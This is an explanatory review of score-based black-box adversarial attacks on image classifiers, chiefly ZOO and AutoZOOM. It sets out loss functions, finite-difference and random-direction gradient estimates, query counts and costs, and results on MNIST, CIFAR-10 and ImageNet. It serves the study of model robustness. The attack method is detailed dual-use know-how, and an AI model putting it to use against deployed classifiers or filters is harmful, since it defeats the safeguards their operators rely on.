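# ZOO, AutoZOOM and score-based black-box attacks on image classifiers

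## Adversarial images and what an attacker can see

A score-based black-box attack slightly alters an image so that an image classifier mislabels it, without the attacker seeing the classifier's weights. The attacker sends in an image, reads the classifier's confidence scores, adjusts the image and sends it again. Each exchange is a query, and the classifier under attack is the target model. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), short for "zeroth order optimisation", used the scores to estimate how a classifier responds to a change in each pixel value, which took up to millions of queries for one photograph. AutoZOOM, a year later, and subsequent attacks reduced the number of queries by orders of magnitude.

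A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour photograph has a red, a green and a blue value, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. From these the network computes one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits Z into scores F that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

F_k = exp(Z_k) / Σ_i exp(Z_i)

The class with the highest score is the label. For a photograph of a bagel that Chen and colleagues used, the network Inception-v3 returned scores for 1,000 classes, including 97.0% for "bagel", 1.15% for "guillotine", 0.07% for "pretzel" and 0.0006% for "grand piano".

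Those 1,000 classes come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that became the usual dataset for testing these attacks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) used a pre-trained Inception-v3 as its ImageNet model, and ZOO and several of its successors did the same. The network ranks the correct class among its top five for 96% of images. Its input is 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 values in total. An image from MNIST, the set of handwritten digits used in much of the earlier work, has 784 values.

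An adversarial image is an altered image that a classifier mislabels but a person would still label correctly. The difference between it and the original is called the perturbation, and it can be very small. Carlini and Wagner made Inception-v3 misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which is one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. An untargeted attack seeks any wrong label, so for the bagel image any of the other 999 labels would do. A targeted attack seeks one chosen label, such as "grand piano", and is harder because most changes that move the image out of the "bagel" class produce some other label. Both kinds of attack normally start from images that the target model labels correctly, since the others are already misclassified.

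### Levels of access

How hard an attack is depends heavily on what the attacker can see. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), reviewed 164 black-box attacks and sorted them by the attacker's access instead of by technique.

A white-box attacker, who falls outside their scheme, has the model's weights and can use backpropagation to compute exactly how the output changes with each input value. A black-box attacker can't do this and gets at most the full list of scores from each query. For the bagel, that list has 1,000 numbers, including the tiny score for "grand piano". Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs in an encrypted enclave on the attacker's own hardware. The owner has hidden the weights, but the attacker can query the model as often as he likes.

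Commercial services more often return scores for only the top few classes, which hinders targeted attacks in particular. If a service lists five classes and the target class, "grand piano", is not among them, the attacker cannot tell whether a change to the image has raised or lowered that class's score. A stricter service returns only the label, "bagel", without a score. An attack that works from labels alone is called decision-based (Suya and colleagues call it "hard-label"). In the most restrictive case, the attacker cannot query the model at all before the final attempt, as when someone writes malware for a victim whose scanner they cannot access. The attacker then has to prepare the attack on other models and hope that it also works on the victim's.

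In their taxonomy, Suya and colleagues also classify attacks by how closely the attacker's own data resemble the target model's training data, whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model, and whether pre-trained models are available. An attack can look better than a rival simply because it started with more images similar to the target's.

Their map was very uneven. Dozens of attacks assume access to the complete list of scores, but only one had explicitly addressed access to just the top few, which they think is the most likely case for deployed services. To test whether neglect alone explained the gap, they adapted a leading full-score attack to a service that returns only the top score, and ran it in targeted mode with a limit of 100,000 queries. It beat the existing attack for that setting but mostly lost to a decision-based attack, which ignores the score. Having more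 information should never leave an attacker worse off, so the methods for partial scores were evidently still immature in 2023.

Services that allow queries usually charge for them or limit their rate, and sending many near-identical images may raise suspicion. In *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models*, Bhambri, Muku and colleagues (2019) therefore list the number of queries and the size of the perturbation as two standard measures of an attack.

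### The size of a perturbation

The literature mostly measures the size of a perturbation by its L2 norm or its L∞ norm. Suppose an image has three grey pixels with the values 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80, and an attacker changes them to 0.53, 0.20 and 0.76. The perturbation is (0.03, 0, −0.04). Its L2 norm is its Euclidean length, √(0.03² + 0² + 0.04²) = 0.05. Its L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, which is 0.04. If the attacker instead changed all three pixels by 0.04, the L∞ norm would still be 0.04, but the L2 norm would rise to about 0.07.

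On a real image, the two norms can differ much more. Changing every one of Inception-v3's 268,203 input values by 0.05 gives an L∞ norm of 0.05 and an L2 norm of about 26, while changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 on both. There is no fixed conversion between the norms, so a result under one cannot simply be read as a result under the other. Some attacks instead use the L0 norm, which counts altered pixels and is 2 in the first example. Carlini and Wagner built attacks for all three norms but did not regard any of them as a perfect measure of what people notice.

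The norm can enter the problem in two ways. In the first, the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. Writing x for the original image, δ for the perturbation and t for the target class:

minimise ‖δ‖ such that the classifier labels x + δ as t, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

In the second form, a norm limit ε is fixed beforehand, and any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that changes the label counts as a success. An attack of the first form keeps shrinking the perturbation after it has found a wrong label, so its query count depends on when it stops, and it is judged by the final distance. An attack of the second form can stop at its first success, so it is judged by how often it succeeds and how quickly. Suya and colleagues observe that methods which estimate gradients tend to do better at the first task and methods which search without gradients at the second, especially under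 the L∞ norm. Comparing query counts across the two forms is therefore not very informative.

### The Carlini–Wagner objective

ZOO took the first form, and took it from Carlini and Wagner, whose attack was white-box. Their difficulty was that a label changes all at once. Until it does, the condition "the classifier labels this as t" gives no hint of which way to move. They replaced it with a function f that is zero or below exactly when the attack has succeeded and that falls gradually on the way there. The attack then minimises a single sum:

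‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z(x′)_i − Z(x′)_t , −κ )

The first term is the squared L2 distance from the original. The second is a margin loss, the logit of the strongest rival class minus the logit of the target. If "bagel" has a logit of 5 and the target, "grand piano", has a logit of 2, the loss is 3, and it reaches zero when the two logits are equal. The constant κ sets how far the target must lead before the loss stops falling. At κ = 0, the target needs only to match its strongest rival, and the rest of the optimization goes into shrinking the perturbation. A larger κ produces a more confident misclassification, which helps if the image also has to fool another model. For an untargeted attack, the margin is the logit of the true class minus that of its strongest rival.

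Carlini and Wagner chose this form by testing seven candidates for f. The best needed perturbations about a third the size of those needed by the worst, cross-entropy, which was the loss that earlier papers had most often suggested. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when the weight c was below 0.1. Above 1, it always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary, so they searched for the smallest c that worked.

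Two parts of this attack, the logits and the gradient of the sum, require access to the model's internals. A service that returns scores has already passed the logits through the softmax, and Carlini and Wagner computed the gradient by backpropagation through the weights. The gradient takes more queries to replace because it has an entry for every input value. An attacker who tests the values of an Inception-v3 image one at a time needs at least 268,203 queries to estimate a single gradient, and the attack normally needs a new gradient at each of hundreds of steps or more.

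### Black-box attacks before ZOO

The established way round this was to compute the gradient on a different network. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) assumed an attacker who sees only labels. The attacker gathers a small set of images, gets labels for them from the target model, and uses these to train a second network, the surrogate model (called a "substitute" in early papers). He then makes a copy of each image, shifted a small step in the direction to which the surrogate's output for that label is sensitive, gets labels for the copies from the target model, and retrains the surrogate. Repeating this adds training images where the surrogate's output is changing, which is where it most needs correcting. Once the surrogate is good enough, the attacker runs a white-box attack on it and submits the resulting images to the target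 model. The attack works to the extent that the images transfer, meaning that those the surrogate misclassifies are also misclassified by the target model.

Papernot and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained and hosted for them. They started with 100 digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad, and after six rounds of copying their surrogate classified only 67.00% of MNIST test digits correctly. Even so, 78.72% of the adversarial images built on it misled MetaMind's model. The rate rose to 84.24% with a surrogate that started from 150 real MNIST images. These rates slightly overstate the attack's effectiveness, because the perturbation could change each pixel by 0.3, nearly a third of the brightness range, and MetaMind's model already misclassified about 5% of unaltered digits.

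The number of queries doubles with each round, so starting with 100 images, six rounds require 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 queries. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) limited this growth by copying only a fixed number of randomly chosen images in the later rounds. For example, three ordinary rounds followed by three that each copy 400 images would reduce the total to 2,000.

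All this happened on small images, digits of 28 × 28 pixels and traffic signs of 32 × 32. Chen and colleagues argued in 2017 that the method could not easily scale to ImageNet. The surrogate would need a capacity comparable to that of Inception-v3, training it would take an enormous number of shifted copies, and the images would lose some of their force in transfer, above all in targeted attacks. They gave no success rate for a surrogate attack on ImageNet, so this was an argument and not a measured failure. (On small images, where they did run the comparison, ZOO succeeded far more often.)

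The argument is plausible, but the number of queries alone doesn't support it. Ten starting images for each of 1,000 classes, doubled six times, would require 640,000 queries, but the attacker makes them only once and can then attack any number of images, whereas ZOO needs new queries for every image. The stronger objections concern training the surrogate and the loss of effectiveness when images are transferred to the target. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) provided independent evidence on transfer, using large models and a large dataset. It found that untargeted adversarial images transferred easily, while targeted ones made by existing methods almost never kept their target label. When the images were built against several networks at once, a large proportion of the targeted ones did keep it, and such images also fooled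 the commercial service Clarifai.com. Transfer therefore worked at scale, but nobody had shown that a surrogate could be built from scratch at that scale using the target's answers. Later attackers could often skip this step because good ImageNet models are free to download and combine well with queries.

*Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) described two earlier attacks that need no surrogate. The first drastically changes 50 random pixels of an ImageNet picture, checks the label, and tries again up to 5,000 times. This often worked, but it could push pixels outside the valid range of brightness. The second uses the score of the true class to choose the pixels. It starts with a random tenth of the image, changing one pixel at a time and recording how far the score falls. It then alters the five pixels that lowered the score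 most, tests the small squares around them next, and continues for up to 150 rounds. The paper describes this as an implicit approximation of the gradient, built from a few pixels.

On ImageNet, the attack changed about half a percent of the pixels. It raised the error rate of one VGG network from 58.27% to 93.59%, and that of the deeper 19-layer version from 46.40% to 72.07%. This means it succeeded on roughly 85% and 48% of the images that the respective networks had originally classified correctly. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan reported the time per image but not the number of queries. Their settings imply a maximum of just under 80,000 queries per 224 × 224 pixel image.

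## ZOO: estimating the gradient one pixel value at a time

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan tested a few pixels at a time and never computed a gradient as such. Chen and colleagues instead kept Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack and replaced only the logits and the gradient. In principle the same replacement works for any gradient-based white-box attack. They chose this one because its perturbations were smaller than those of rival attacks and its images transferred better to other models.

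Suya and colleagues treat ZOO as the first attack to estimate the gradient for every input value by finite differences, which means changing a value slightly and measuring how the output changes. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had already described an attack that used scores without a surrogate model. Chen and colleagues don't cite them in the ZOO paper, where the account of earlier black-box attacks centres on surrogates.

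### A margin loss from scores

ZOO's loss is Carlini and Wagner's margin with each logit Z replaced by the natural logarithm of the corresponding score F:

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} log F(x′)_i − log F(x′)_t , −κ )

Chen and colleagues set κ, the lead required of the target class t, to 0 in their own attack.

An attacker who receives exact scores loses nothing by this replacement. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

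log F_k = Z_k − log Σ_i exp(Z_i)

The second term is the same for every class, so it cancels when one log score is subtracted from another, and log F_i − log F_t equals Z_i − Z_t. The attacker therefore works with the same margin as a white-box attacker who reads the logits. Chen and colleagues give a more practical reason for the logarithm. A well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the score, and they found the attack needed the logarithm to reduce that dominance.

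The bagel photograph shows how much it matters. Inception-v3 gives "bagel" 97.0% and the target, "grand piano", 0.0006%, so the log margin is ln(0.97 / 0.000006), or about 12.0. The attack has to bring this down to zero. (An untargeted attack would start from a margin of only 4.4, because the runner-up, "guillotine", has 1.15%.)

Now suppose a small change to the image doubles the score of "grand piano" and leaves the score of "bagel" unchanged. This is real progress for the attacker. The log margin falls from 12.0 to 11.3, but the difference between the raw scores only falls from 0.969994 to 0.969988.

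The raw difference also steers the attack towards the wrong class. Softmax scores must add up to 1, so a small rise in the logit of "guillotine" lowers the score of "bagel" by an amount proportional to the current score of "guillotine". This shrinks the raw difference between "bagel" and "grand piano" over 900 times as much as an equal rise in the logit of "grand piano" would. An attack on raw scores would therefore start by making the bagel look more like a guillotine. The log margin doesn't change with the logit of "guillotine" unless that class overtakes "bagel" as the highest-scoring class other than "grand piano".

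This makes the attack dependent on very small scores. A service that rounded its scores to four decimal places would return 0 for "grand piano". Chen and colleagues define log 0 as minus infinity, so the loss would start out infinite and small changes to the image would not show how to reduce it.

### Two queries for one slope

To find how the loss changes with one input value, ZOO raises that value by a small amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the results:

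ĝ_i = ( f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i) ) / 2h

Here e_i is a list of zeros with a single 1 in position i, so only value i changes. Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001 throughout. For a pixel whose red value is 0.5, the attacker sends one image with that value raised to 0.5001 and another with it lowered to 0.4999. If the losses are 11.9932 and 11.9936, the estimate is −0.0004 / 0.0002 = −2, which means raising the red value lowers the loss at a rate of 2 per unit.

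Measuring on both sides makes the estimate more accurate because the error shrinks in proportion to the square of h, rather than to h as with a one-sided difference.

A small h has drawbacks, though. The formula divides by 0.0002, so an error of 0.001 in either loss shifts the estimate by 5, more than enough to reverse the sign in the example. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) proposed randomising the model's outputs to defend against attacks that depend on such differences. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, h is about a fortieth of one step, so saving the two test images as ordinary 8-bit files would erase the difference between them. With these settings, the attack needs a target model that accepts fractional pixel values, as the researchers' own copy of Inception-v3 did. Holistic AI's toolkit includes a version of the attack, *holisticai.robustness.attackers.ZooAttack*,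 that sets h to 0.2 by default, 2,000 times as large.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that numerical accuracy is a concern but argue that an attack seldom needs an accurate gradient. They cite the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a white-box attack that finds adversarial images even though it ignores the size of each slope and uses only the sign, moving every pixel value up or down by the same amount.

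With one more query, the attacker can also estimate the second derivative, which describes how the slope itself changes:

( f(x + h·e_i) − 2f(x) + f(x − h·e_i) ) / h²

The attacker already has the two outer terms from estimating the slope. The middle term is the loss of the current image, which takes one query and can be reused for every pixel value, so the second derivative needs almost no extra queries. But it is much more sensitive than the slope to errors in the loss. Dividing by h² turns an error of one millionth in the loss into an error of 100 in the second derivative, while the same error shifts the slope by only 0.005.

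### Updating without the full gradient

Estimating a complete gradient for Inception-v3 takes 536,406 queries, at two per value. Even a 64 × 64 colour image would need 24,576. *Prior Convictions* (2018) calls the number of queries this basic approach needs prohibitive because it grows in proportion to the number of input values.

ZOO therefore uses coordinate descent, which changes the image without first estimating a complete gradient. It picks one input value at random, estimates its slope from two queries, changes that value, and then picks another. Chen and colleagues compare this to training networks on large datasets, where each update uses a small sample of the training examples. Because a graphics processor (GPU) evaluates many images in parallel, they worked in batches, estimating the slopes of 128 values in each iteration and then changing all 128. That takes 256 queries, so about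 2,095 iterations use as many queries as one complete gradient, and each iteration starts from an image that the earlier ones have improved.

The attack still has to decide how far to move each value. Chen and colleagues tried two rules. The first adapts ADAM, a standard optimiser for training neural networks, to single values. For each value i it stores a running average of the slopes (M_i) and of their squares (v_i):

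M_i ← 0.9·M_i + 0.1·ĝ_i

v_i ← 0.999·v_i + 0.001·ĝ_i²

x_i ← x_i − η · M̂_i / √v̂_i

The hats mark a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero. The correction depends on how many times the attack has updated that particular value, so each value has its own counter. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The first time a value is updated, the corrected averages are ĝ_i and ĝ_i², so the fraction is +1 or −1 and the value moves by the step size η. On ImageNet η was 0.002, about half a level on the 0–255 scale. The first update thus uses only the sign of the slope, as FGSM does, which helps explain why rough estimates are good enough. Later updates also depend on how consistent the slopes have been.

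The second rule is Newton's method. It divides the slope by the second derivative, so a pixel value moves further where the loss curves more gently. If the estimated second derivative is zero or negative, the rule uses the slope alone.

ADAM was generally faster than Newton's method and usually gave smaller perturbations. However, according to the notes to IBM's published code, *ZOO-Attack*, ADAM usually works better once its parameters are tuned, while Newton's method is more stable close to the best solution. The errors in the second derivative may partly explain Newton's weaker results, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

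Researchers still study estimating slopes one value at a time, now also for optimising networks without backpropagation. *Turning Stale Gradients into Stable Gradients* (2026) favours coordinate descent across all of a network's parameters. It cites evidence that updating the parameters in turn can converge considerably better than estimating the gradient along random directions, which gives noisy estimates and needs large batches. AutoZOOM switched from coordinate-wise estimates to random directions, so the better choice evidently depends on the problem.

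### Making the search smaller on ImageNet

Coordinate descent lets the attack change the image before it has estimated the full gradient, but the image has 268,203 values. In 1,500 iterations of 128 values each, the attack could update at most 192,000 of them. Chen and colleagues added several techniques for large images.

The most important one limits what the perturbation can look like. ZOO searches over a small image y of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, and enlarges it to 299 × 299 by bilinear interpolation, the ordinary method of resizing that blends neighbouring pixels. The attack adds the enlarged version to the original photograph. Writing D for the enlargement, the problem becomes

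minimise ‖D(y)‖₂² + c · f(x + D(y))

The photograph keeps its full resolution and only the perturbation is coarse. Each value of y now controls a blurred patch, with patch centres about nine pixels apart. With 3,072 values instead of 268,203, one pass through them takes 24 iterations.

But a search space this small may not contain a successful perturbation, so the second technique, which Chen and colleagues call a hierarchical attack, starts with a small y and enlarges it. When progress in the 32 × 32 space slows, the attack resizes the current y to 64 × 64 (12,288 values) and continues from there. Later it does the same at 128 × 128 (49,152 values). The coarse stages give the attack a good starting point in a larger space that would be slow to search from scratch.

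Choosing which values to update also becomes worthwhile in the larger spaces. Corners and edges of a photograph usually matter less than the main object, and the changes that the attack has already made show where the important parts are. For each colour channel, importance sampling divides the image into an 8 × 8 grid of regions and finds the largest change so far in each region. It then picks values with a probability proportional to the largest change in their region, so a value is four times as likely to be picked if that change is 0.04 than if it is 0.01. In the bagel photograph, the changes were concentrated in certain parts of the image and were strongest in the red channel. The sampling requires no queries, because it relies on changes that the attacker already knows. ZOO doesn't use it at 32 × 32, so that the attack explores the whole space first.

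Chen and colleagues' last technique is to reset ADAM's stored averages when the attack first succeeds. In the 128 × 128 space, each value is updated on average once every 384 iterations, so its stored averages may be hundreds of iterations out of date. Once the attack has succeeded, the margin loss is zero and can't go lower, so the attack should use its remaining iterations to shrink the perturbation. Without the reset, averages from when the image still had to move towards the target would keep pushing it that way.

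### The bagel test

Chen and colleagues measured what each technique contributed by running a targeted attack on the bagel photograph, then repeating it with one technique switched off at a time. They deliberately made the test hard by choosing an image on which their untargeted attack in the 32 × 32 space had already failed, and a target with a very low score.

The attack used a fixed weight c of 10, so the sum it minimised started at about 120 (10 times the log margin of 12.0, with no perturbation yet). The run lasted 20,000 iterations, or 260 minutes on one consumer GPU. The search space grew to 64 × 64 at iteration 2,000 and to 128 × 128 at iteration 10,000. The query counts in the table are the iterations multiplied by 256.

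| Run | First success | Queries to first success | Final L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All techniques | iteration 15,227 | 3.90 million | 3.425 |
| Without importance sampling | iteration 17,403 | 4.46 million | 3.635 |
| Without the ADAM reset | iteration 15,227 | 3.90 million | 3.479 |
| Without stepwise growth | none | none in 5.12 million | – |

The run without stepwise growth reduced the loss only from 120 to 62.4. Chen and colleagues conclude that the technique is extremely important and that the large search space makes the attack infeasible without it. They do not give the size of the space in that run. If it was the full 268,203 values, each value received fewer than ten updates on average, and the comparison does not separate the benefit of a smaller space from the benefit of enlarging it in steps. The earlier failure in the 32 × 32 space is some evidence that a small space alone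 would not have been enough for this image, though that attempt had only 1,500 iterations.

Importance sampling brought the first success forward by 2,176 iterations, or about 557,000 queries, a useful saving of an eighth. The reset reduced the final L2 norm by less than 2%, a minor improvement. ZOO picks its values at random, and Chen and colleagues report one run per setting, so different random picks might have shifted either figure. The result for stepwise growth is much less likely to be due to chance, because that run was far from succeeding when it stopped.

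For the successful image, the score of "bagel" fell from 97% to about 0.6%, and that of "grand piano" rose from 0.0006% to just over 0.6%, which made it the top class. The other 998 classes must then share almost 99% of the score, with none of them above "grand piano". The network therefore had very little confidence in any class, and "grand piano" was only narrowly ahead. This follows from setting κ to 0, which requires no minimum lead over the other classes. A system that ignored labels with low scores would have rejected this one. A larger κ would require a larger lead, and presumably more queries and a larger perturbation, but Chen and colleagues did not try it on ImageNet.

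The paper's only targeted attack on ImageNet uses this photograph. IBM's instructions for reproducing the experiment also use a single image, number 69 in the set. The test shows that a hard targeted attack on a large network was possible with scores alone. A single image can't establish a success rate, and it gives little evidence of how well the schedule of 2,000 and 10,000 iterations suits other images.

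### Results on small images

The broader evidence comes from MNIST digits and from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Chen and colleagues took 100 correctly classified images from each dataset and attacked each one towards each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 900 targeted attacks per dataset. They used 200 images for the untargeted attacks. The images are small enough that ZOO could search over all their pixel values without resizing or importance sampling.

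The ZOO paper compares ZOO with Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack on the same networks, and with attacks through a surrogate model. The table gives success rates, with the mean L2 norm in brackets.

| Attack | MNIST, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box Carlini–Wagner | 100% (1.481) | 100% (2.007) | 100% (0.180) | 100% (0.380) |
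| ZOO with ADAM | 100% (1.496) | 98.9% (1.987) | 100% (0.200) | 96.8% (0.399) |
| ZOO with Newton | 100% (1.515) | 98.9% (2.057) | 100% (0.236) | 97.0% (0.542) |
| Surrogate, Carlini–Wagner | 33.3% (3.611) | 26.7% (5.272) | 25.3% (2.971) | 5.3% (5.744) |
| Surrogate, FGSM | 40.6% | 7.5% | 76.1% | 11.5% |

On these datasets ZOO comes very close to the white-box attack. With ADAM, its perturbations are about 1% larger on untargeted MNIST and 11% larger on untargeted CIFAR-10. On targeted MNIST they are slightly smaller on average, probably because ZOO failed on about 1% of these attacks and its mean likely leaves out the hardest cases. The two attacks also had different settings. On MNIST, ZOO ran for 3,000 iterations and the white-box attack for 1,000, but each ZOO iteration updated only 128 pixels, while each white-box iteration updated all of them.

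MNIST also required a small change to the method. Carlini and Wagner had kept pixel values between 0 and 1 by writing each as (1 + tanh w)/2 and optimising w, which can take any value. Most pixels in a digit are nearly black or nearly white, where this function is almost flat. At a pixel value of 0.999, changing w by 0.0001 shifts the pixel by only 0.0000002, so the estimated slope is lost in rounding error. Chen and colleagues therefore optimised MNIST pixels directly and clipped any value that left the range. On CIFAR-10, where fewer pixels are at the extremes, they kept the tanh form because it converged faster.

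The lead over the surrogate attacks is very large, even though the comparison favoured the surrogate in one way: it had the same architecture as the target model, which a real attacker would usually have to guess. On the other hand, surrogate attacks had done better elsewhere. Papernot and colleagues had misled MetaMind's digit classifier with 84.24% of their images, also starting from 150 real digits. Chen and colleagues got 40.6% from their surrogate with FGSM on MNIST, even though they allowed each pixel to change by 0.4 instead of 0.3. The two experiments had different target models and five rounds of copying instead of six, so the gap doesn't show that anything was wrong. It does suggest that the results of surrogate attacks vary a great deal with the set-up, and that they can exceed 40.6%.

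ZOO outperformed the surrogate attacks, but it was allowed far more queries. Doubling a set of 150 images five times takes 4,800 queries, which serve for all the surrogate attacks. For every single attack, Chen and colleagues let ZOO try up to nine values of the weight c, with up to 3,000 iterations each on MNIST. That allows up to 27,000 iterations, or 6.9 million queries, though a run stopped early if the loss had not fallen for 100 iterations. The paper's results table doesn't show this difference because it lists minutes, and by that measure ZOO looks quite practical. An untargeted MNIST attack took 1.38 minutes on average, against 0.48 for the white-box attack. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10, where a targeted attack took 3.95 minutes against 0.16.

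### Results on ImageNet

For untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, Chen and colleagues used 150 photographs that were at least 299 × 299 pixels and skipped any that the network already misclassified. The attack searched only the 32 × 32 space and stopped after 1,500 iterations, which took about 20 minutes. Searching for the best c would have taken too much computation, so they fixed c at 10, as in the bagel test.

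ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of the images, with perturbations that had a mean L2 norm of 1.199. The white-box attack succeeded on all the images, with a mean norm of 0.373. ZOO's perturbations were about 3.2 times as large but still very small. Spread evenly over the image, a norm of 1.199 would change each value by about 0.6 on the 0–255 scale. Chen and colleagues describe the altered images as visually indistinguishable from the originals and show examples, but they report no test with viewers.

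The number of images is slightly uncertain because 88.9% is not a whole number of successes out of 150. They may have drawn 150 photographs and then dropped the misclassified ones. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) report 78% accuracy for their pre-trained Inception-v3. At that rate, about 117 of the 150 would remain, and 104 successes out of 117 is 88.9%. Other totals also fit, such as 128 successes out of 144. The sample was probably smaller than 150, but this doesn't change the result much.

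Chen and colleagues conclude that ZOO performs comparably to the white-box attack, which is fair for small images but too generous for ImageNet, where ZOO failed on about one image in nine and changed the others more. They expected more iterations to improve both the success rate and the size of the changes. This is plausible, since they set the limit of 1,500 iterations to save time. The 32 × 32 grid also can't reproduce the fine detail that a white-box perturbation can have. They did not rerun the whole set with more iterations or a larger grid, so their paper doesn't show how much of the gap would close.

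*ZOO* also lists reducing the number of queries among its aims, but it reports results only in minutes and iterations, so readers have to work out the query count themselves. It notes that 1,500 iterations evaluate 192,000 slopes, fewer than the 268,203 values in the image. But each slope takes two queries, so the run uses 384,000 queries, or 256 per iteration, which is more than the number of values. Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018) give the same figure per iteration in *AutoZOOM*. When they ran ZOO on 50 targeted ImageNet attacks, the successful ones took 2.2 million queries on average, so the bagel's 3.9 million was high but not extraordinary.

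ZOO's running times are a poor guide to how long an attack on someone else's model would take. Both ImageNet experiments averaged about 3 milliseconds per query, with the network running in batches on the attacker's own GPU. If a service answered ten queries per second, the untargeted run of 384,000 queries would take almost 11 hours, and the attack on the bagel image would first succeed after four and a half days. The attacker might also have to pay for queries. Ilyas and colleagues noted in 2018 that the image-recognition company Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries for one of its classifiers, after the first 2,500. At that price, the untargeted run would have cost about $900, and reaching the first success on the bagel image would have cost more than $9,000.

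## AutoZOOM: random directions and a smaller search space

ZOO uses two queries to estimate the slope for a single pixel value. AutoZOOM uses two queries to estimate the slope in a random direction that involves every value being searched, then adjusts all of those values at once. Tu and colleagues, who include four of ZOO's five authors, released the attack in 2018 and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2019. The name is short for "autoencoder-based zeroth order optimisation method".

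AutoZOOM keeps ZOO's objective, which is the squared L2 norm of the perturbation plus a weight times the log margin, with no minimum lead for the target class. Tu and colleagues write λ for the weight that Chen and colleagues call c. AutoZOOM changes how the attack estimates the gradient and adds the option of using a trained network, instead of ordinary resizing, to enlarge a small perturbation to the size of the image.

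### One slope in a random direction

A direction u is a list of numbers, one for each value under search, whose Euclidean length is 1. AutoZOOM draws one at random, with every direction equally likely, and compares the loss at the current image x with the loss a short distance β away:

g = b · ( f(x + βu) − f(x) ) / β · u

The fraction is a single number, the slope of the loss in direction u. Multiplying it by u gives a list with an entry for every value, and the attack uses this list as its gradient estimate. The constant b sets the scale of the estimate.

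Suppose an image has only two values and the true gradient is (−2, 1), so the loss falls when the first value rises or the second one falls. In the direction (0.6, 0.8), the slope is −2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = −0.4. With b = 1, the estimate is −0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.24, −0.32), and its second entry has the wrong sign. A step against the estimate adds 0.24 to the first value and 0.32 to the second. This is a poor step, but it still lowers the loss, which changes by about −2 × 0.24 + 1 × 0.32 = −0.16.

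The attack can improve its estimate by averaging over q random directions. Each direction needs one query of its own, and all of them share the query for f(x), so the estimate takes q + 1 queries. Tu and colleagues treat NES, a method by Ilyas and colleagues that also uses random directions, as parallel work.

The distance β involves the same compromise as ZOO's h. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* that if β is too small, noise can swamp the difference between the two losses. AutoZOOM sets β to 1/d, where d is the number of values. If d is the 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image, β is about 0.0003. That is the length of the whole change, so each value shifts by only about 0.000006, or 0.0015 of a step on the 0–255 scale. Ordinary 8-bit files would erase even ZOO's test changes, which were about 17 times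 as large per value, so AutoZOOM also needs a target model that accepts fractional pixel values.

### How wrong one estimate is

Tu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average squared error of the estimate ḡ. It holds for any differentiable loss whose gradient does not change too abruptly, and the constant L measures how fast the gradient can change:

E‖ḡ − ∇f‖² ≤ 4 · η(b) · ‖∇f‖² + ((2q + 1)/q) · b²β²L²

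η(b) = b²/d² + b²/(dq) + (b − d)²/d²

The attacker can make the second term small by choosing a small β. The first term doesn't depend on β, so Tu and colleagues look for the b that minimises η. Setting the derivative to zero gives

2b/d² + 2b/(dq) + 2(b − d)/d² = 0

Multiplying by d²/2 turns this into b(2 + d/q) = d, so the best value is

b* = dq / (2q + d)

When d is much larger than q, b* is close to q, and AutoZOOM simply uses b = q.

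Substituting b* back into η gives (d + q)/(d + 2q). For d = 3,072 and q = 1, this is 3,073/3,074, or about 0.9997. An attacker who sent no queries and assumed a zero gradient would have b = 0 and η = 1, so by this measure the estimate is only 0.03% better than none. The factor of 4 weakens the guarantee further, because it allows a squared error of almost 4‖∇f‖², while a zero estimate has a squared error of exactly ‖∇f‖². The theorem is useful for choosing the scale of a step, but it does not show that any single estimate is accurate.

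If the loss is linear near the image, the error can be calculated exactly. With q = 1 and b = 1, the average squared error is (1 − 1/d)‖∇f‖², which for 3,072 values is again about 0.9997 times ‖∇f‖². The choice of scale is therefore sound, and the factor of 4 comes from loose steps in the proof. The usual alternative, b = d, makes the estimate correct on average, but the average squared error of a single draw is then 3,071 times ‖∇f‖². This is consistent with the primer's statement that the error of this version grows in proportion to d.

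The bound becomes misleading when there are many directions. As q grows, b* approaches d/2 and η approaches 1/2, which wrongly suggests that half the error can never be removed. In the exact calculation, the best b approaches d and the error falls to zero, but slowly. With 3,072 random directions, about half of the squared error remains, while measuring the 3,072 values one at a time would give the gradient almost exactly for the same number of queries.

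Tu and colleagues also make a small mistake when they say that b = 1 gives the estimator used in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013). The formulas look the same, but Duchi and colleagues scale their directions so that the estimate is correct on average. For directions drawn from a sphere, this requires a length of √d, which corresponds to b = d in AutoZOOM's notation.

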